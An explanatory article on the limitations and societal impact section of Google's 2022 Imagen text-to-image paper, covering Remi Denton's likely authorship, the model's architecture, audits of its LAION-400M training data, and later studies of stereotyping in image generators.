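# Emily Denton and the limitations and societal impact section of Google's Imagen paper

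## The Imagen paper and Denton's part in it

Imagen is a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture from a written description. Fourteen researchers at Google presented it in May 2022, when such programs had only just become good enough for their output to pass as photography. OpenAI had announced the best-known rival, DALL-E 2, the month before. Saharia, Chan and colleagues reported in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL-E 2 and three other systems, both for quality and for how well they matched the prompt.

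The authors released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo. In the paper's closing section, Section 6, "Conclusions, Limitations and Societal Impact", they cited possible misuse, harmful content in the training data, and social bias in the generated images. One of the fourteen authors was Emily Denton, a researcher on the history and politics of machine learning datasets, who now publishes as Remi Denton and uses they/them pronouns. Much of Section 6 is on Denton's subject, but it is harder to establish whether Denton wrote it.

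The paper has two versions, a preprint from May 2022 and the text published later that year in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The versions differ in what they disclose about the training data, but Denton's role is the same in both.

### How Imagen works

Imagen is a chain of four neural networks. The first is a text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the image-making networks can use. For this the authors used Google's T5-XXL, an existing language model trained on about 800 gigabytes of text and no images. They left it unchanged while training the rest of Imagen, which saved computation because they could encode every caption once and store the result. It also meant that any associations T5-XXL had learned from web text carried over into Imagen unaltered.

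The next network makes a very small picture, 64 pixels by 64. It is a diffusion model, which means that it makes an image by removing noise step by step, starting from pure noise. To train it, the authors took pairs of images and captions, some from Google's internal collections and some from LAION-400M, a public dataset gathered from the web. They mixed random noise into each image and adjusted the network until it could recover the original from the noisy version and the caption. In symbols, training minimises the average of

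w_t ‖x̂(α_t x + σ_t ε, c) − x‖²

where x is the real image, c the caption, ε the noise, and x̂ the network's guess at the clean image. The quantities α_t and σ_t set how much picture and how much noise go into the mix at noise level t, and w_t sets how heavily errors at that level count. The expression contains the training images, their captions and noise, and no other standard of a good picture. Suppose that most of the images captioned "nurse" in a collection show women. A model that draws mostly women for "nurse" is then doing what its training rewarded.

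At each step of generation the network makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

w · (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) · (estimate without)

This method is called classifier-free guidance. When w is 1, only the prompted estimate is used; raising w above 1 pushes the image further towards the prompt. High values had tended to produce garish, oversaturated images, and one of the paper's technical contributions is a way to prevent this by rescaling pixel values at each step. Saharia and colleagues note that an older form of guidance improves quality but reduces diversity, and loss of diversity is one of the concerns they discuss in Section 6.

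Two more diffusion models enlarge the small image, first to 256 by 256 pixels and then to 1024 by 1024. Both also receive the encoded prompt, so they add new detail as well as sharpening the image. In one demonstration, the authors made a small image from a prompt beginning "A photo of", gave the enlarging models a prompt for an oil painting, and got an oil painting of the same scene.

Above all, the authors stress that using a larger language model as the encoder improved the images more than enlarging the 64-pixel diffusion model did. Imagen was not trained on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, but it scored 7.27 there on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 10.39 for DALL-E 2.

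### Denton's career

Denton's doctorate, from New York University's Courant Institute, was in machine learning and focused on unsupervised learning and generative models of images and video, according to *Data, Power, and AI Ethics* (2022), Princeton University's notice for a seminar Denton gave in April 2022. At Google they moved to studying the social effects of AI and the conditions under which people develop it. By the time of the seminar, their research centred on the histories of datasets and the norms, values and work practices behind them. The seminar was to cover the concerns researchers had raised about prevailing ways of building and using datasets, and the strengths and shortcomings of the proposed remedies. The Imagen preprint came out in May 2022.

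Denton had also spoken publicly on the ethics of generative models about a year before Imagen. In 2021 they gave an invited talk at a workshop on synthetic data at ICLR, another of the main machine learning conferences. ICLR's listing for the talk, *Ethical Considerations of Generative AI*, places Denton on Google's Ethical AI team. It has a biography where the abstract would normally go, so it shows the talk's topic but not its argument.

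Denton has continued to work on the subject since. Google Research's *Remi Denton* page lists a study of eight focus groups in which 25 people with disabilities discussed how text-to-image systems depict disability. Participants repeatedly encountered the same few reductive archetypes.

### Who wrote Section 6

Denton is the sixth of fourteen authors on the paper. Three authors (Chitwan Saharia, William Chan and Mohammad Norouzi) are marked for "equal contribution", and five more (Saurabh Saxena, Lala Li, Jay Whang, Jonathan Ho and David Fleet) for "core contribution". Denton has neither mark, and the title page gives e-mail addresses only for the eight authors who have one.

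The marks probably track work on building and testing this particular model. Denton's lack of one does not show how much Denton mattered to the paper or who wrote which parts. Tim Salimans, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on classifier-free guidance, is also unmarked, though Saharia and colleagues say Imagen "depends critically" on that technique.

Neither version of the Imagen paper states what each author contributed, as some machine learning papers do, so the evidence of Denton's part is indirect. The best of it is in the reference list. The conference version cites three works that Denton wrote or co-wrote. The earliest is a technical paper from 2015 by Denton, Soumith Chintala, Arthur Szlam and Rob Fergus, which describes an image generator often called LAPGAN. LAPGAN started from a small image and added detail in stages as the image grew. Saharia and colleagues cite it among earlier systems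 that chained models together. Imagen also works from small images to large ones, so its design belongs to a line of work that Denton had taken part in seven years earlier, though LAPGAN used a different kind of network.

The other two, which Denton co-authored, are 2021 papers on machine learning datasets. They are two of the four references for a single sentence in Section 6 about whether people know their data is in a dataset and have consented.

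This fits the idea that Denton drafted the passage. It fits almost as well with a colleague drafting it, who either asked Denton what to cite or already knew the literature, in which Denton was prominent. Other people near the project also had relevant expertise. The authors thank Kathy Meier-Hellstern, Austin Tarango and Sarah Laszlo, none of whom is an author, for help in bringing "important responsible AI practices" to the project. Laszlo later worked with Denton on the same kind of question. *Remi Denton*, an author page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, lists a 2024 study of national stereotypes in text-to-image output that both helped write.

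The first paragraph of Section 6 sums up the technical results on encoders and guidance, and any of the core contributors could have written it. The next five paragraphs discuss limitations and social impact, and one of them draws on the team's human evaluations and internal tests of the model. Any NeurIPS paper needed some discussion of this kind, whoever was on the team, because the conference had authors complete a checklist on limitations, negative social effects, consent and offensive content. Five answers on the Imagen checklist refer to Section 6.

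Denton's expertise and the citations make it plausible that they wrote the passages on data and social harm, but the paper contains no firmer evidence. The section is in the first person plural throughout, including "our decision not to release Imagen", so it is formally a joint statement by all fourteen authors.

### A later study of limitations sections

Four years after the Imagen paper, Denton co-wrote a study of limitations sections. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) analysed these sections in papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing. Denton is the fourth of six authors, three at Google and three at Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of EMNLP 2026.

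The collection held 16,067 sections, too many to read, so the team divided the work between people and language models. One model cut each section into short units of meaning. A second gave each unit a label from a list, such as "data scarcity" or "potential for misuse", and could propose a new label if none fitted. A model then grouped the proposed labels and recommended what to do with each group, and the researchers decided. The list of limitation types grew from 18 to 40 over four rounds. The researchers also kept labels for statements that are not limitations, such as claims of strong performance and plans for future work.

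To test the labelling, members of the team coded 150 papers by hand. Compared with their labels, the model's scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. Agreement was about the same with the model included as an annotator (0.647, where 1 is perfect) as among the humans alone (0.644), though both figures are only moderate. The labels are usable for trends across thousands of papers, but less so for any single paper.

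EMNLP's 2022 requirement that papers include a limitations section worked, at least on the surface. Fewer than one paper in ten had one before the requirement, 97.8% did at that year's conference, and all did by EMNLP 2025. Authors most often use the section to state the scope of their work, such as having tested only English or only small models. Such statements appear in 63% of the sections overall, and the share rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. The sections are short, with a median of roughly 140 to 150 words in most years since the requirement, but authors came to include more kinds of limitation over the whole period.

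By comparison, few papers mention social harms. About 10% mention skewed or unrepresentative data, but only 2.8% mention a risk of bias or unfairness in the system or dataset, 1.5% mention misuse, and 1.4% mention other social and ethical risks. Papers written entirely at large companies do not differ significantly on any of these from papers with no large-company authors. The field of research makes more difference, and papers in human-centred language processing mention social and ethical risks at nearly six times the expected rate.

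Those low figures may miss some ethical concerns, because Thaeprasit and colleagues counted only text under the heading "Limitations", and authors at these conferences can put ethical concerns in a separate statement. The hand-coded test used the original list of labels, which had none for bias and fairness risks, so the 2.8% has been checked less than the figure for scope. The team also points out that self-reports show what authors chose to disclose, which may not be what was wrong with the work.

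The study's most pointed findings concern the order in which authors present limitations and other statements. When a limitation is followed directly by another kind of statement, that statement is a promise of future work 40% of the time, against 33% if the order were random. The team calls this pattern, along with following a limitation with an excuse, the "soft landing". Claims of strong results also appear just before limitations more often than chance would predict, most of all when the limitation is that the method performed poorly. In 2025 the team found 90 papers whose limitations sections, by the model's labelling, contained no limitation. Some authors proposed an extension as future work without admitting that the present study lacked it. The order of statements alone cannot prove that authors meant to soften their limitations, and Thaeprasit and colleagues do not claim that it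 does.

This study covers language-processing papers, so it does not include Imagen, and it has no bearing on who wrote Section 6. But Section 6 also softens its limitations by mentioning future work. The phrase "future work" appears there four times, each time about something the authors had not yet done.

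## What the paper says about its training data

Saharia and colleagues trained Imagen on roughly 860 million pairs of images and captions, about 460 million from Google's internal datasets and about 400 million from the publicly available LAION-400M. The captions were English alt text, the descriptions attached to images on web pages. Site owners write alt text for blind visitors' screen readers, but also to rank higher in search results, so it often describes the image badly.

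Those figures describe the whole pool of data, and the model may have been trained on some of it more than the rest. Training ran for 2.5 million steps of 2,048 pairs each, enough to go through the pool about six times. The authors do not state in the main text whether they drew on the two halves evenly.

### How the two versions differ

The preprint and the conference version give the same totals but describe the cleaning differently. In the preprint, Saharia and colleagues write only that "a subset" of the data was filtered to remove noise, pornographic images and toxic language. They do not name the subset or give its size, so a reader could not tell whether it included any of LAION-400M.

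In the conference version, they identify the filtered data as FIT400M, a set of 400 million examples that they describe as a cleaned version of "the Alt-Text dataset". They also changed the preprint's description of LAION-400M from "one of our data sources" to "another one of our data sources". The change makes it clear that the filtered set was separate from LAION-400M, in which outside auditors had found pornography and racist slurs.

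FIT400M accounts for 400 million of the 460 million internal pairs, and the other 60 million or so have no named source. The main text does not explain how the filter worked, what counted as toxic or how much the filter removed. The authors also do not state whether they filtered LAION-400M themselves before training. The contrast they draw suggests that they did not, although the dataset came with tags for suspected sexual content that they could have used.

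FIT400M also had a similar origin to LAION-400M. For the Alt-Text dataset, the Imagen paper cites a 2021 Google paper by Chao Jia and colleagues, who had gathered over a billion images with alt text and presented skipping "expensive filtering or post-processing steps" as an advantage. *Multimodal datasets*, the 2021 audit of LAION-400M by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe on which Section 6 relies, criticised that passage as an example of the belief that enough data makes up for bad data. Birhane and her colleagues also thought it "almost certain" that the filtered private datasets of large technology companies had the same problems as LAION-400M. They had no access to those datasets, so this was a guess. The Imagen paper gives no figures on FIT400M that would count against it, and outsiders could audit only the public half of Imagen's data.

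### The critique in Section 6

Before discussing Imagen's own data, the authors criticise their field's reliance on what they call "large, mostly uncurated, web-scraped datasets". They grant that this approach has brought rapid technical progress, but object that people may not know their data is in such a dataset or have agreed to it, and that audits keep finding stereotypes and derogatory associations with marginalised groups. A model trained on the data may reproduce those associations and so cause representational harm, which means depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaving it out.

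The Imagen paper extends the criticism to the text encoder, whose biases would have remained even if the researchers had cleaned all the images and captions. The researchers write that they "do not directly address these challenges in this work".

Much of this is close to Denton's earlier research. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2021), which Denton wrote with Amandalynne Paullada, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others, surveys published work on the failings of machine learning datasets. It covers harm to the people represented, flaws that make models look more capable than they are, and the research culture that produces both. It mainly recommends that researchers document and analyse datasets more carefully, with qualitative as well as quantitative methods. The Imagen paper makes a similar point when it praises "rigorous dataset audits and comprehensive dataset documentation".

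For *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Denton collected about 500 computer vision datasets and analysed the publications describing 114 of them to see what dataset creators chose to report and treated as good practice. They mainly argue that these creators value efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over an acknowledged standpoint, and work on models over work on data.

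Denton was also the lead author of a 2021 critical history of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that was long the standard test of image recognition. Denton and four co-authors closely read the main texts about ImageNet's creation and influence. They argued that the project rested on a drive to collect ever more data and on the assumption that computation could establish what images mean, and that it hid the work of the people who labelled the images. The Imagen paper cites the other two papers but not this history. Birhane and colleagues cite all three in their audit.

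Section 6 covers only part of this work. It mostly discusses what the finished datasets contain, and has much less on how people build them. It does not address whether a text-to-image model needs hundreds of millions of scraped images, though the history of ImageNet would have been a reason to raise that question.

### What the authors disclosed on the checklist

On the NeurIPS checklist, the authors promised more about their data than Section 6 contains.

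In answer to a checklist question about consent, Denton and the other authors wrote that they discuss "the lack of consent from data subjects in web-scraped data". This answer is franker than the discussion itself, which is a single sentence reporting that others have raised concerns about awareness and consent. That sentence does not state that Imagen's own data includes people who never agreed to its use.

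They also answered that Section 6 describes the licence of their public data, but it does not. They could easily have described it. Announcing the dataset in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, Schuhmann (2021) put the list of links and captions under a Creative Commons licence that allows almost any use, and added that the images "are under their copyright". The licence therefore does not give users the photographers' permission to use the images. Birhane and colleagues objected that this left users responsible for avoiding copyright violations, and wanted a stricter licence that would limit the data to research.

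The authors were also asked whether they had discussed personally identifiable information or offensive content, and they answered yes. Section 6 does discuss offensive content, but it has nothing on personal information beyond the sentence on consent.

### The audit of LAION-400M

LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets, built LAION-400M in 2021 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its volunteers extracted images that had alt text and scored each image and its text with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well the two match. They discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. The published dataset consists of links and captions, and users download the images themselves. In the announcement, Schuhmann warned that the dataset was "non-curated" and not meant for "any real-world production or application".

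Birhane and colleagues began with the 12 September 2021 version of LAION's search portal. Searches for ordinary words such as "big", "Aunty" and "Nigerian" returned images from pornographic websites, and some results showed rape. They judged the results for "CEO", "beautiful" and "terrorist" to be stereotyped.

The portal used CLIP to choose its results, so the search tool might have been at fault. The team therefore checked the dataset's text directly. They downloaded the records of all 413.9 million entries and pulled out every caption containing "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Nun" or "Latina". They counted how many of these entries had one of seven terms in the caption or the image's web address. The terms were "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and an obscenity. The last two columns below show how LAION's automatic tag for explicit images classed the entries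 with a listed term; it classed most of the rest as "unsure".

| Word in caption | Captions found | With a listed term | Share | Tagged explicit | Tagged unlikely to be explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34.1% | 164 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16.5% | 273 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28.2% | 918 | 4,013 |

These shares cover only captions containing the three words, about 89,000 in total, or two in every 10,000 entries. The team picked the words because searches for them had kept returning explicit images. The list of terms would also catch innocent entries, such as an advertisement for an adult-sized nun costume. The team's description does not rule out that the check matched letters anywhere in a web address, in which case "hot" would have matched "photo". Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that proper filtering would need far more sophisticated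 methods than theirs.

They took the last two columns as evidence that LAION's tag was unreliable, because it had classed 79% of the "Desi" entries with a listed term as unlikely to be explicit. But the tag may have been right about many of them and the keyword list wrong. Somebody would have to look at the images to find out. The two methods agree better for "Latina", where the tag was "explicit" or "unsure" for 62% of the entries.

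For LAION's own estimate, Schuhmann reported that the team had checked 3,456 samples by hand and found 12 explicit ones, or about 0.35%. He concluded that a rate below 1% was low enough "to make this not an issue". The automatic tag had missed eight of the 12. If the sample was representative, the full dataset held about 1.4 million explicit images, though with only 12 cases the true number could easily be half that or nearly double. The estimate came out before the audit, and LAION's later statements on the safety of its datasets, from 2023 and 2024, do not mention the audit.

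The two sets of figures are compatible because LAION estimated how often a random image is explicit, while the auditors looked at the images paired with particular words. The auditors' approach matters more for representational harm. A model learns what to draw for "Latina" largely from images captioned "Latina", and hundreds of millions of harmless pictures of other things do little to correct it. The audit gives good reason to think that some words were paired with badly skewed images, though its exact percentages are too rough to rely on.

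Birhane and colleagues also showed how the CLIP filter could make the data worse. They scored a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins against two captions. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, so LAION's filter would have discarded the pair. A caption calling her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31 and would have passed. They wrote both captions themselves, so the example shows that the filter could favour a sexist description, but not how often it did.

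### From the data to the model

Saharia and colleagues wrote that training on such data "risks" reproducing its associations. They had no measurement of how far that happens, and nobody had one for LAION-400M until Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in it in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*.

The team worked from a copy downloaded in September 2022, when about 9% of the images were no longer available. Software located the people in each picture, and the team kept about 200 million detections that were large enough to judge. Three existing AI models labelled a sample by perceived gender, and the team used the cases where the models agreed to train a classifier, which then labelled the rest. They built a second classifier for perceived race or ethnicity in a similar way. When two people checked 648 images, their agreement with the classifier on race and ethnicity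 was 0.638, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.654.

About 42% of the detected people appeared to be men and 35% women. In images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times their share of the dataset overall, the share perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share perceived as White was 22% lower. These counts show patterns across the whole dataset that are related to some of the offensive associations the 2021 audit found through chosen searches.

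To test whether models pick up such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles and descriptions, such as "sailor". For each word, they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed only women. They then measured each word's gender leaning in trained models. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures from prompts like "A picture of a sailor" and counted the women. For versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, they compared how strongly the model associated each word with photographs of women and of men.

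A straight line fitted to the results predicted about 60–70% of the models' gender bias from the data alone. The figure was 63–64% for Stable Diffusion. For the main CLIP model, it ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on the photographs used in the test.

The 60–70% figure is the share of the variation in bias between words that the training data accounts for. If images captioned with one word show more women than images captioned with another, the models usually lean the same way. This does not mean that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias. The figure would be 100% even for a model that exaggerated every imbalance in its data by the same factor. To measure the effect of balancing, researchers would have to retrain a model on altered data, which Girrbach and colleagues leave to future work.

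The study is also limited by its labels, which record how people look to a classifier with only two gender categories, not how they identify. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not perceived as White. The tested versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger successor that the team expected to resemble LAION-400M.

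The team also did not test Imagen. More than half of Imagen's data came from Google's internal sets, and its text encoder had learned from text alone, so the relationship could be stronger or weaker in Imagen. The gender stereotypes that the Imagen paper reports in the model's pictures of professions are what one would expect from the team's result. At least for gender, there is now good evidence from similar systems for Section 6's inference from biased data to a biased model.

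### LAION-400M since the paper

In December 2023, David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported finding child sexual abuse images through links in LAION-5B in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). The researchers mainly used software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so they did not have to view the material, according to the group's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They counted 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

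LAION (2023) responded by temporarily taking down its datasets, and told 404 Media that these included LAION-400M. Fortune (2023) covered the findings and noted that Google had built Imagen on "a LAION dataset". But all the published counts are for LAION-5B, which Imagen did not use. LAION-400M may well have contained such material too, because it drew on the same web archive and LAION had relied on automatic filters to keep the material out of both datasets. At LAION-5B's rate of confirmed cases, LAION-400M would have had roughly 70, but this is only a rough guide.

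LAION (2024) released a cleaned LAION-5B the following August, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists kept by child protection organisations. Many of those links were probably dead. LAION concluded that the best current filters were not reliable enough on their own, and advised anyone building a dataset from the web to use these organisations' lists. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information. Some of them did, which is an example of the consent problem that Section 6 covers in one sentence.

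LAION-400M is available again in some form. LAION has a dataset called "relaion400m" on the hosting site Hugging Face, where users must share their contact details before they can download it. The page doesn't describe the dataset, so it is unclear what LAION changed. Any changes would not affect copies people already had or models already trained on them, including Imagen.

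## What the paper says about bias in the generated images

In Section 6, Saharia and colleagues also say that Imagen may lose some of the variety in its training data, draws people less convincingly than other subjects, and reproduces social stereotypes. They published numbers only for the claim about drawing people, the one least related to social bias.

Their underlying concern is representational harm, a term they use without defining it. This harm is damage to how people see a group, including how its members see themselves, and it can occur without anyone losing a job or a loan. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* describes some experimental evidence for it, a study in *Nature* whose participants looked at images of men and women in stereotypical roles. Three days later, their gender biases were still stronger than before, unlike those of people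 who had read biased text instead.

Stereotyped images cause this harm directly, and a loss of variety causes it when the missing images are of a particular group. Badly drawn people do not cause it if the model draws everyone equally badly. If the model drew some groups worse than others, that would be a quality-of-service harm, but the paper does not break its ratings down by group.

### Mode dropping

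The paper's term for losing variety is "dropping modes". A mode is a cluster of similar examples in the data, such as pictures of women among pictures of pilots. A model drops a mode when it rarely or never produces images like those in the cluster, even though its training data included such examples.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of the pilots in the training images are men. A model that matches its data will draw men 70% of the time. A model that draws men 90% of the time has lost two thirds of the women and made the imbalance worse. Better data would fix the first model, but the second also has a problem in how it learns or how it generates pictures.

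Guidance, the method Imagen uses to push a picture towards its prompt, is one possible cause. In an idealised account, a guided model favours each image in proportion to

p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w

where w is the guidance weight. If men and women are equally common in the training images as a whole, the odds of drawing a male pilot are 7 to 3 raised to the power w. With w at 1, the share of men is 70%. At 1.35, the weight the authors used on the 64-pixel model for their COCO score, it is 76%, and at 2.6 it is 90%. Real models follow this rule only roughly, so the numbers show the direction of the effect and not its size in Imagen.

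Saharia and colleagues present mode dropping as a danger for "all generative models", but they did not measure it in Imagen. Earlier in the paper, they credit diffusion models with avoiding "mode collapse", an extreme form of the same fault that affected an older type of image generator. The two statements are compatible, because a model can avoid collapse and still produce too few of the rarer images. Testing Imagen for mode dropping would require counting the same feature in the training images and in the output, and only Google had both.

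### Realism in pictures of people

The published figures come from a test of realism. The researchers took 200 random captioned photographs from COCO and used Imagen to generate a picture for each caption. Raters saw each picture beside the real photograph and chose the one that looked more real. The researchers kept only raters who got at least 80% of the control questions right, which left 73 ratings per image. If Imagen's pictures had looked as real as the photographs, raters would have chosen them half the time.

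In a separate test, raters judged whether the caption accurately described the picture. A score of 100 means that everyone answered "yes". The authors then repeated both analyses without the captions that mentioned people.

| Captions | Imagen chosen as more real | Caption match, Imagen | Caption match, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39.5% | 91.4 | 91.9 |
| None mentioning people | 43.9% | 92.1 | 92.2 |

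Saharia and colleagues instead give 39.2% and 43.6% in the prose of both versions. They do not explain the discrepancy, but the gap is 4.4 points either way. The caption scores barely differ, so Imagen was drawing people when asked, but less convincingly.

The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different captions. Scenes without people may be easier to draw for other reasons, such as being simpler. On the other hand, the gap understates the difference between pictures with and without people, since the overall figure includes both. If half of the 200 captions mentioned people, Imagen's rate on those would have been about 35%, but the paper does not give the number removed. The word list used for filtering includes "child" and "toddler" but not "children" or "baby", so some captions mentioning people probably remained in the second set.

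None of this measures social bias. A model that drew every doctor as a light-skinned man could still score 50% if the men looked real.

### Stereotypes

The authors found in "small scale internal assessments" that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting professions. They also found social and cultural biases in pictures of activities, events and objects, but gave no examples. An image model can show bias in pictures of objects by defaulting to one culture's version of them. Science News Explores describes a test in which researchers found that an image model represented doors with no stated location as closer to North American doors than to Asian or African ones.

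Saharia and colleagues call their assessment preliminary and give no prompts, sample size or rates. They do not say who judged skin tone or gender, or what they compared the results with, so "lighter" could mean lighter than the world's population or than the people in the training images.

The findings are still believable. The authors had full access to the model and good reason to present it well, and Girrbach and colleagues later found gender bias in similar models. A reader can conclude that the biases were strong enough to notice in a small test, and can tell their direction. But the paper does not show whether women made up 40% or 2% of the engineers in Imagen's images, whether Imagen was more biased than DALL-E 2, or whether it exaggerated the imbalances in its data.

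The authors could have done more to test for social bias. For the paper, they built DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, and used it to compare Imagen with other models in areas such as colour, counting and spatial relations. They say DrawBench has a "similar motivation" to an earlier project that tested models for both social bias and visual reasoning, but none of the DrawBench categories they describe tests for social bias.

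### The measure the authors proposed

Saharia and colleagues wrote that few methods existed for evaluating social bias in text-to-image models, and that the field needed a "conceptual vocabulary" for the harms. They planned to work on both. As a possible measure they suggested adapting normalized pointwise mutual information, which they took from a 2021 paper on model bias by Osman Aka and colleagues. It expresses how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

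nPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of images that contain each thing, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. The score is 1 if the two things only appear together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never appear together. For example, if 1,000 pictures show one person each, 500 women and 500 men, and 90 of the women and 10 of the men are nurses, the score is about 0.24 for "nurse" and "woman" and about −0.35 for "nurse" and "man". If being a nurse were unrelated to gender, there would be about 50 nurses of each gender.

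Researchers could use such a score to search thousands of pairings for strong associations without first deciding what the correct proportions are. But a person or another model would have to label every picture, and the score does not separate harmful associations from harmless ones such as "woman" and "wedding dress", which would also score highly.

### Denton's later studies

In later work on image models, Denton has mostly taken a different approach by asking people from the groups depicted what is wrong with the pictures. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby, Denton and colleagues recruited 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. The participants attended two focus groups each and suggested prompts in between. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts and ran each one through two of four models: DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion,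 Imagen and Parti, another Google model. They had excluded employees of major technology firms, so the people judging Imagen and the other models were outsiders.

The participants described three kinds of failure. Some pictures missed the subject altogether. For example, the models could imitate Monet and Picasso, but not the Pakistani painter Sadequain. Other pictures defaulted to a dominant culture. Bangladeshi participants saw Indian clothing and Hindi text in pictures meant to show their country, and Imagen and Parti drew Western-looking churches for "A photo of a house of worship". Participants also complained about clichés. One who had hoped to see Peshawar's markets and old woodwork got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws".

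The churches are an example of the cultural bias that Section 6 of the Imagen paper mentions but does not illustrate. They are the only Imagen output in the figures of the study by Qadri and colleagues, which does not compare the four models. Participants saw four images per prompt, too few to estimate how often a failure occurs. All the participants spoke English, and the researchers suspect that they were largely upper-class and urban.

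*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, Qadri and colleagues, 2024), which Denton also co-wrote, is based on the focus groups with disabled people mentioned earlier. The models tested included DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up without Denton, reports that participants identified 17 kinds of stereotype. The models often showed disability as an unhappy person in a wheelchair, drew assistive devices wrongly, or borrowed the look of superhero and horror films. Participants sometimes disagreed about good representation, but one suggestion was to show several varied images for each prompt.

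*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) repeated part of this study with automated counting. Nearly 100% of the images for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair, although most disabled people do not use one. This could be mode dropping, or it could be faithful copying if the web images captioned with "disability" mostly show wheelchairs. Counting the generated images is not enough to tell which.

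The third study, *ViSAGe* (2024), by Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues including Denton, gives the numbers that the other two lack. The researchers started from an existing list of stereotypes about nationalities and kept 385 attributes that annotators agreed a picture could show, such as "sombrero". They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only model they tested, to generate 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities. Annotators marked which attributes they saw, choosing from the stereotypes for that nationality and an equal number of random attributes. On average, the stereotyped attributes were three times as likely to appear as the random ones.

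Jha and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could override the stereotype. For each nationality, they compared pictures from a plain prompt with pictures from prompts that added a stereotyped or a non-stereotyped attribute. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the plain pictures were closer to the stereotyped ones than to the non-stereotyped ones. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like those of "a poor Bangladeshi person", while the same change made a clear difference for Swiss people. The pictures generally varied less for nationalities from the Global South.

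The threefold figure is rough because random attributes seldom fit anyone. For Swedes and Togolese, the annotators saw no random attributes in the images, which makes the ratio infinite. Some of the listed stereotypes, such as "dark" for Sudanese people, are accurate for many members of the group. Jha and colleagues write that they are not calling for images free of stereotypes, and they leave developers to decide which attributes a model should avoid. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024 because of its own difficulties with such decisions.

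None of the three studies gives a rate of stereotyping for Imagen or Google's newer image models, so they only partly fulfil the plans in Section 6. Qadri and colleagues supplied some of the missing vocabulary by describing three kinds of failure. Denton also co-wrote a formal taxonomy of harms in 2025, listed on the ACL Anthology's *Remi Denton* page, but it covers harms from language models to transgender and nonbinary people.

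### Who writes the prompts, and who uses the pictures

In the South Asian study, the researchers had the final say over the prompts and pictures. Google's *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility* (2025) gave its 21 participants more control. They had a range of disabilities and health conditions, and they wrote and edited their own prompts, as they would in everyday use. They found harms that involved race and class as well as disability.

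*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) introduced INCLUDE-BENCH, a benchmark for disability stereotypes in image models. Stereotypes differ between disabilities, so counting wheelchairs is not enough to measure them. Psychologists have found that people tend to see those with neurocognitive conditions as warm but incompetent, and those with psychotic conditions as hostile and incompetent.

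In the 2026 follow-up, Mack, Jiang and colleagues asked 103 participants to rate images of disabled people from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 model, for use in a presentation. After reading a one-page guide to disability stereotypes, participants were significantly less likely to use the stereotyped images. But some were willing to accept a stereotype to make sure the person looked disabled. In a smaller study with ten people, participants who wanted to remove a stereotype often struggled to find a prompt that would do it.

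## Why Google withheld the model, and what it released later

Saharia and colleagues had two reasons for keeping Imagen from the public: its training data and its pictures were biased, and people could use it to harass or deceive others. They spread the case from bias over several paragraphs of Section 6 and never set it out as one argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Web-scraped datasets, LAION-400M among them, contain harmful associations with marginalised groups.
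2. A model trained on such data risks reproducing those associations.
3. Imagen showed social bias in small internal tests.
4. Researchers had few methods for measuring this bias in text-to-image models.
5. The harm would fall mostly on people who already face discrimination.
6. Google should therefore not release Imagen for public use yet.

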